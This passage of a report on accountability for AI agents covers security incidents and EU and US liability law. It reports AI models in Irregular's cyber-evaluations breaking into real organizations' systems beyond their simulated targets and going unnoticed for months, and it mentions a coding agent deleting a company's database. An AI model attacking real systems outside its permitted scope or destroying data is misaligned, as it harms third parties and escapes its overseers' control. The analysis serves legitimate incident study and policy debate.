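A second attack came in the night before 12 November, this time through the company's website. Mittwald shut down customer logins again and said it had found no sign that the attackers had accessed its internal systems. On 13 November the logins were back, but the MCP server was still offline and Mittwald had not published the detailed report it had promised for that week. The company had revoked all the stolen tokens, but it couldn't replace passwords stored in customers' projects, so customers still had to do that themselves.

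### Three AI companies and one testing vendor, 2026

The security company Irregular tests how well unreleased AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into the systems of real organizations during its tests. The models were supposed to attack only simulated targets in an environment with no internet connection, but the environment was connected to the internet.

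The earliest incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). They were discovered after a July break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, ComplexDiscovery reports, and OpenAI staff learned that their models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI published its account on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to start checking 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. By the next day, Anthropic had found six that reached outside organizations. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and on 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case involving OpenAI's models. Meta disclosed its own case on 6 August, The Next Web (2026) reports.

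The companies disagree somewhat about who was responsible for the test environment. Meta said that Irregular had wrongly allowed its model to use the internet. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and admitted that either company could have caught the problem by checking the connections or reading the logs more carefully. It said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes part of the problem to an oversight by its engineers, who had given a simulated target the name of a real company. Irregular also says that realistic tests sometimes need internet access, and promises to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers. Together, these accounts suggest that nobody had written down who decided whether a test could use the internet and who checked the result.

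The accounts of who informed the affected organizations are incomplete. Anthropic tried to contact the three affected by its incidents on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. In the most serious case, its model had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. If those rows contained personal data, the organization may have had its own duty to report a breach, but it couldn't have known this until someone told it. OpenAI (2026) writes that affected third parties "were notified", and Irregular writes that it ensured this, but neither identifies who notified them.

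Even the number of victims is uncertain. Irregular says that all the later disclosures refer to the same underlying issue as Anthropic's, and that models from several of its customers attacked the same real company. That company may appear in the disclosures of two or three AI developers. Each developer could see only what its own model had done, so only Irregular could tell the victim how many models had attacked it.

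Irregular also explains why it didn't find the problem in its logs sooner. Its tests consist of simulated attacks, so existing monitoring tools flag nearly everything the models do as suspicious. The real attacks occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. This reasonably explains why staff reading the logs missed them, but it applies less to a tool that checks only whether traffic leaves the test network. In a separate series of tests that began on 25 July, models exceeded limits set by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. OpenAI reports that the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and that staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute told OpenAI six days later.

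Irregular has fixed the environment, added safeguards and expanded its manual reviews. OpenAI is reviewing how it agrees with outside testers on internet access and incident notices, and Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models. Irregular wants companies to agree before an incident on rules for sharing transcripts of model runs, since the transcripts are evidence but may contain details that would harm the victims.

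### The European Commission's planned investigations

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests on 14 October. The request to OpenAI concerns the break-in at Hugging Face, which didn't involve Irregular, and the request to Anthropic concerns the three outside organizations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

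Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, and that formal investigations could open that month. The decision may be delayed until January, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). Companies that break these rules face fines of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

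Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. On one reading, this covers the companies' work, since they were measuring their models' capabilities before release. A broad exemption would also avoid discouraging companies from searching their own records and publishing what they find, as Anthropic did.

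The Commission can point to other parts of the Act. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, which doesn't fit an accident well. Article 55 helps the Commission more. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that may stem from a model's development. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt.

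The answer may also differ by model. The exemption is most plausible for one of the three Anthropic models, an internal research model. For the other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, it would matter whether they were already on the market during the tests. The exemption looks narrower than its supporters suggest, but no court has ruled on it.

Whatever the Commission decides, these powers are aimed at companies that provide general-purpose models. Irregular ran the environment and had the only logs covering several developers, but it doesn't provide such models. The AI Office would probably have to get Irregular's evidence through the two AI companies or with Irregular's agreement.

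### What the five cases have in common

In every case a vendor held records or data that nobody else could replace, but other organizations often had to supply information the vendor lacked. Microsoft learned where to look from the State Department's alert, and Drift's customers had to search their own support cases to learn what the attackers could use.

In each incident, the cause remained partly unknown, even though most of the companies had specialists and money. The first public account was wrong or incomplete in at least three cases: Microsoft's blog post, Google's initial warning about Drift, and Crane's belief that three months of bookings had been lost. An investigator should date each finding and tell people when it changes, which Microsoft failed to do for months.

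The time between the first known harmful act and its discovery varied widely. It was a few minutes at PocketOS, 8 days at Mittwald, 12 days for Drift, 31 days at Microsoft and about three months in Irregular's tests. If logs were kept for only 7 days, like the tool server's in the insurer's example, the record of that first act would have been lost before anyone noticed the act in four of the five cases. Keeping logs for 30 days would still have lost it in two, though in Microsoft's case by a single day. Keeping them for six months would have preserved it in all five.

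Who noticed the problem followed no such simple pattern. A customer noticed in the Microsoft and PocketOS incidents, and the vendor noticed in the Mittwald incident and apparently in the Salesloft one. In Irregular's tests, one of the AI companies noticed, prompted by another's disclosure. People at the end of the chain, such as a rental firm's customers or an agency's clients, depended on someone else to tell them.

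Five publicized cases can show that such failures happen, even to large and competent companies, but not how often. If the five were a random sample of all such incidents, a feature found in every one would show with 95% confidence only that at least 55% of incidents share it, since 0.55 to the fifth power is about 5%. The sample is far from random, because companies and journalists publicized these cases for their large damage or famous names. It omits incidents that nobody detected and small ones that engineers quickly resolved. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly argued that the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic did not establish an industry pattern.

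The five cases also differ from the insurer's, which began with a false statement about a person. They all involved stolen access, intrusion or destroyed data, which can trip an alarm or stop a service from working. An agent that reads "history of fraud" and refers a claim looks normal in any security log, so the insurer might take much longer than Mittwald did to discover the problem.

| Case | Detection | Decisive evidence | Notice | Remedy |
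|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email, 2023 | The State Department, 31 days after the first known access | A mailbox log sold with the premium licence; Microsoft's own records for most victims | Microsoft and federal agencies warned victims separately over several weeks | Microsoft cancelled the key and later gave standard customers the logs |
| Drift tokens, 2025 | Salesloft and Salesforce acted 12 days after the copying began | Salesloft's systems for the theft of tokens, Salesforce's logs for the copying, customers' own files for the consequences | The two vendors told customers, who told their own customers; Google later widened the warning | The vendors revoked tokens and took Drift offline; customers replaced exposed passwords and keys |
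| PocketOS database, 2026 | PocketOS, within ten minutes | Railway's request records and stored copies | The founder alerted Railway publicly and helped the rental firms himself | Railway restored the data within about three days and made such deletions reversible for 48 hours |
| Mittwald's MCP server, 2026 | Mittwald, after 8 days | Mittwald's logs | Mittwald emailed affected customers and gave agencies texts for their clients | Mittwald revoked the tokens and kept the server offline; customers replaced stored passwords |
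| Irregular's tests, 2026 | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest incident | Each AI company's transcripts, and Irregular's logs across its customers | Anthropic contacted three organizations; the sender is unclear in OpenAI's case | Irregular fixed the environment and added checks; the Commission may investigate OpenAI and Anthropic |

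## Paying for harm when the cause cannot be traced

Suppose the customer works for a bank. During the fraud investigation, the insurer contacts her employer, which dismisses her. A court later puts her loss at 100,000 euros, made up of 95,000 in lost earnings and 5,000 for distress. At least three companies contributed. The insurer's clerk attached the wrong record, the memory service dropped the words "not confirmed", and the agent platform put two copies of the accusation into the context without showing that they came from the same source. Each company can truthfully say that its mistake might have done no harm without the others.

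### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty in his 1980 paper *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for any of them. People usually blame either the person at the top or the whole group, but Thompson argued that both answers distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's own acts or omissions helped cause the result, and whether that person acted freely and knowingly.

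That test is sensible for assigning blame, but it doesn't work well for deciding compensation. The customer has lost 100,000 euros, yet nobody is very blameworthy. The clerk didn't know that an agent would read the file, and the memory service's engineers had never heard of the customer.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, one of which is the problem of many hands. The others are that people treat bugs as inevitable, that they are tempted to blame the computer, and that software companies keep ownership of their programs while refusing liability for them. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) restates the four barriers for machine learning.

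*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that the problem has since become harder. A company used to build other firms' components into one finished product. Now those firms often run the components themselves, as services they can change or withdraw, and typically no single company controls the whole chain. Each company also has an "accountability horizon" beyond which it can't see who else is involved. It usually knows the firms it deals with directly and perhaps the firms those deal with. The insurer's customer knows only the insurer. Researchers can't identify the other companies for her, because they have documented few of these business relationships, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

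### Full compensation under GDPR Article 82

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, an injured person doesn't have to work out each company's share of the responsibility. She has to show that somebody infringed the regulation and that the infringement caused her financial or emotional damage. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service over political profiling, the EU Court of Justice held that an infringement alone doesn't entitle anyone to compensation, but that the damage doesn't have to meet a minimum level of seriousness.

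The insurer, as controller, can avoid liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Blaming the clerk is not enough. In *juris* (2024), a German legal publisher kept sending advertising to a lawyer who had objected to it. The court held that a controller can't avoid liability just by showing that somebody under its authority made the mistake.

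A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. The memory service acted against its instructions if the insurer had told it to preserve expressions of doubt, but it has a much better defence if the contract didn't cover this. The model provider may owe nothing, even though its model produced the decision to refer the claim, because the provider did what the insurer hired it to do.

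When several companies are liable for the same processing, Article 82(4) makes each one liable for the entire damage, which lawyers call joint and several liability. The customer could collect all 100,000 euros from the insurer, or from the memory service if it was also at fault, but no more than 100,000 in total. The company that pays can then claim the others' shares under Article 82(5). The companies, rather than the customer, have to work out the percentages, and they have the records and lawyers to do so.

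The customer still has to prove that the accusation cost her the job. Rules about sharing liability won't help her if her employer was already planning to dismiss her.

### What the Product Liability Directive adds

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the start one day earlier by correcting the original wording, "after 9 December". An agent already in use by then comes under the new rules if an update or its own continued learning later changes it substantially.

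Software is a product under the directive, even if customers only use it over the internet, and an AI provider counts as its manufacturer. So does a company that develops software for its own use, which could include an insurer that built its own agent. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer if the component made the whole product defective. Components include "related services", which are digital services the product needs to perform one of its functions. An agent's memory service fits that definition well.

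The manufacturer must have integrated or supplied the component, or consented to someone else doing so. Merely making a connection technically possible is not consent. A manufacturer could therefore argue that it isn't liable for an unknown repair-estimate tool that the agent found in a public directory.

Information is not a product either, so the clerk's note can't be a defective product even if it is false, but software that restates a suspicion as a fact might be one.

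The directive's rules on evidence are its most useful part for anyone harmed by an agent. A claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which can include documents the defendant has to compile for the purpose. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The European Union's example of such a failure is a product that lacks the logging the law requires.

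Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such defects. If the evidence is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court will also presume a defect, or its causal role, when the claimant shows that it is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

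The claimant may also have to disclose relevant evidence if the defendant shows a need for it to contest the claim. But the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a claimant who sues only the agent platform may never see the memory service's records and would do better to sue both.

None of this recovers the bank employee's salary, however, because the directive excludes pure economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't result from injury or damaged property. It compensates people for death, personal injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Privacy infringements and discrimination don't qualify by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling agents under their own brand will have to pay for harm to people, even without proof of fault, but not for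 money an agent loses. PocketOS, the company whose database a coding agent deleted, would get nothing either, because only individuals can claim.

Personal injury includes medically recognized psychological harm. If the accusation made the customer clinically depressed and too ill to work, she could claim her lost earnings. She would still have to persuade a court that the software lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect, and courts may hesitate to call software unsafe because it summarized an insurance file badly.

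### Late national laws and a withdrawn directive

A directive takes effect through national law, and not every country is ready. In Germany, the new rules cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's consultation on its draft law ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government hadn't sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). An Austrian claimant generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, but the courts must interpret existing Austrian law in line with it as far as the wording allows, and the claimant might be able to seek compensation from the state for the delay.

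The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on a company's fault. It would have covered pure economic loss wherever national law did, so it could have helped the bank employee. It would have let courts presume that a company's fault led to the AI system's output. For a system that was not high-risk, such as the car-claims agent, the presumption would have applied only if that link was excessively difficult to prove. The planned disclosure orders covered only high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

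The European Parliament debated reviving it in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability act, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said the AI Act was enough. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, agrees with Kokalari. Recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic have shaped the debate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members saw a gap in protection when large companies' experiments harm outsiders. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants an act that covers testing and development. Such an act would help organizations that a model attacks during a test, but it would do little for someone falsely accused by a deployed agent unless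 it also covered deployers and their smaller vendors.

### Vendors and deployers in American courts

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 82. Injured people rely on state law and on statutes for particular fields, and they often must first show that they can sue a vendor. The vendor will say that it has no contract with them and that its customer made the decision.

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing that defence. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, someone who acts on another's behalf, because the employers had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting applicants to it.

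On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, including from people outside the state who had applied for jobs elsewhere, because it allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that Lin also allowed a claim that the software used signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, to proceed. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its technology looks only at qualifications. No court has yet found that the software discriminated.

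The case matters to other vendors because of its scale. According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's tools. One case against a vendor can cover a fault that would otherwise require a separate lawsuit against each employer. Employers can still be liable, though, because the federal agency that enforces these laws holds them responsible for the tools they buy.

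Other American cases support the same conclusion. SafeRent, which scored prospective tenants for landlords, argued that it didn't make housing decisions, but it failed to get the whole case dismissed and agreed in 2024 to pay more than $2.2 million. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a Florida judge in 2025 allowed product liability claims against both the company behind a chatbot and Google, which allegedly made a component. The parties have since settled. Companies that deploy these systems have also been sued. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners allege that an insurer's automated fraud screening subjected their claims to extra scrutiny, and in 2023 a judge let part of the case proceed.

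These rulings decide whether a case may continue, and most concern discrimination or physical harm. Many states restrict negligence claims for pure economic loss, so an American in the bank employee's position might have to rely on her insurance contract or sue for defamation. Many states have also limited joint and several liability. If each company owed only its own share and the one responsible for 30% had gone bankrupt, she would receive 70,000 instead of 100,000.

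### What caps and indemnities do

Vendors' contracts usually limit what a business customer can recover. A liability cap sets a maximum, often the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Other clauses exclude indirect losses. In an indemnity, by contrast, one company promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. Software vendors commonly offer one for copyright claims, and may demand one from customers for claims arising from misuse of the product.

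Cobbe and colleagues describe how large providers offer smaller customers standard terms that disclaim liability for whatever happens through their services and let the providers change those services at will. This is the modern version of the barrier Nissenbaum described in 1996. Large deployers pass on losses in similar ways. JPMorgan, for example, leaves an AI agent's losses with the client, ActuIA reports.

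A liability cap agreed between two companies doesn't bind the injured person, who never signed it. The Product Liability Directive expressly forbids contracts from limiting a manufacturer's liability to her. It does let a manufacturer that builds in a small software company's component agree not to reclaim compensation from that company. The three-person firm that prices car doors could negotiate that protection, but it would still be liable to anyone injured by a defect in its software.

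### Dividing 100,000 euros

Suppose the customer sues the insurer under Article 82 and it pays her in full. The insurer had instructed the memory service to preserve doubts and the platform to label copies, but neither did. A court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the insurer, 30% to the memory service and 20% to the platform. The percentages are illustrative, and the table ignores legal costs.

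| Situation | Insurer recovers from memory service | Insurer recovers from platform | Insurer's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records, no caps | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Memory service's liability capped at 12,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 | 68,000 |
| No record of how the summary changed | 0 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| No such record, and platform's liability capped at 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 95,000 |

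The customer receives 100,000 euros in every row, as long as the insurer can pay.

Without a log, the insurer will struggle to prove to the customer that it was not responsible. It will also struggle in a claim against the memory service, because the claimant normally has to prove what the service did wrong. The memory service is then better off than if it had kept a good log. The insurer can correct this by borrowing the directive's disclosure rule for the contract, so that the parties presume the service was at fault if it can't produce an agreed record. With that clause and no cap, the third row would return to 50,000.

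The result also depends on whom the customer sues. If she sued the memory service, it would pay her 100,000 euros and claim 50,000 from the insurer and 20,000 from the platform. It would bear its full share of 30,000, because an ordinary cap limits only what the insurer can claim from it. A careful vendor avoids this with an indemnity that requires the insurer to refund anything the vendor pays above the cap.

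If the platform had hired the memory service, the insurer could claim both companies' shares from the platform, because the platform is liable to the insurer for its sub-processor's failures. Suppose the platform's contract with the insurer caps liability at 40,000 euros, and the memory service's contract with the platform caps it at 12,000. The insurer recovers 40,000 of the 50,000 it is owed and bears 60,000. The platform gets 12,000 back and bears 28,000, more than its own share of the blame. Companies in the middle of a chain therefore have good reason to make the caps in their contracts match.

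### Whether the deployer should pay first

The problem of many hands has led some scholars to argue for strict or enterprise liability, according to a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper published on Jotwell, a site where academics review legal scholarship. Under these rules, an organization pays for harm from its activities without proof of individual fault. For agents, this would make the deployer, here the insurer, pay first. The customer already knows the insurer and has a contract with it. The insurer chose to let an agent refer claims, saves money by doing so, and can spread an occasional loss across many policies. It also chose the vendors, and having to pay for harm gives it a reason to demand good logs before signing with them.

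One objection is that the insurer can't control what its vendors do. Cobbe and colleagues warn that rules aimed at downstream companies may shield the producers who designed the technology and profit from it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls it incoherent to make one member of a supply chain responsible for an outcome that several produced. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) describe a similar unfairness to individuals, such as a therapist who must step in when a chatbot gives dangerous advice and takes the blame without any real power over the system. They want the companies at each layer of the supply chain to answer for their own contributions and rely on contractual guarantees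 from their suppliers.

The objection is right about who should bear the loss in the end, but that isn't a reason to make the customer find that company. She can't measure from outside what each company contributed or knew, and the companies may not be able to either. Guarantees from each layer would also not cover harm that comes from the combination, such as when two copies of one accusation look like separate evidence. If the deployer has to pay first, the job of finding the cause falls to a company with contracts and access to records.

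That is fair only if the deployer can then recover the vendors' shares, and low caps prevent this. They also weaken the vendors' reasons to improve. Suppose the memory service keeps dropping doubts, which causes one such loss a year at each of 200 deployers. Its 30% shares would total 6 million euros a year without caps, but 2.4 million if each were capped at 12,000. A fix costing 4 million would therefore save the service money within a year only without the caps. A large insurer may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but small deployers usually can't, so the law would have to limit such caps for them.

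The deployer shouldn't be the only company the customer can sue, either. A car insurer can probably pay 100,000 euros, but a two-person brokerage using the same agent might go bankrupt. Some liability insurers have started to exclude harm from generative AI, so the brokerage's policy might not cover it. The customer would then need a direct claim against the memory service or the platform. Article 82 allows that claim only if she can show that the vendor breached its own duties or the instructions it was given, and she needs the vendor's records to show this.
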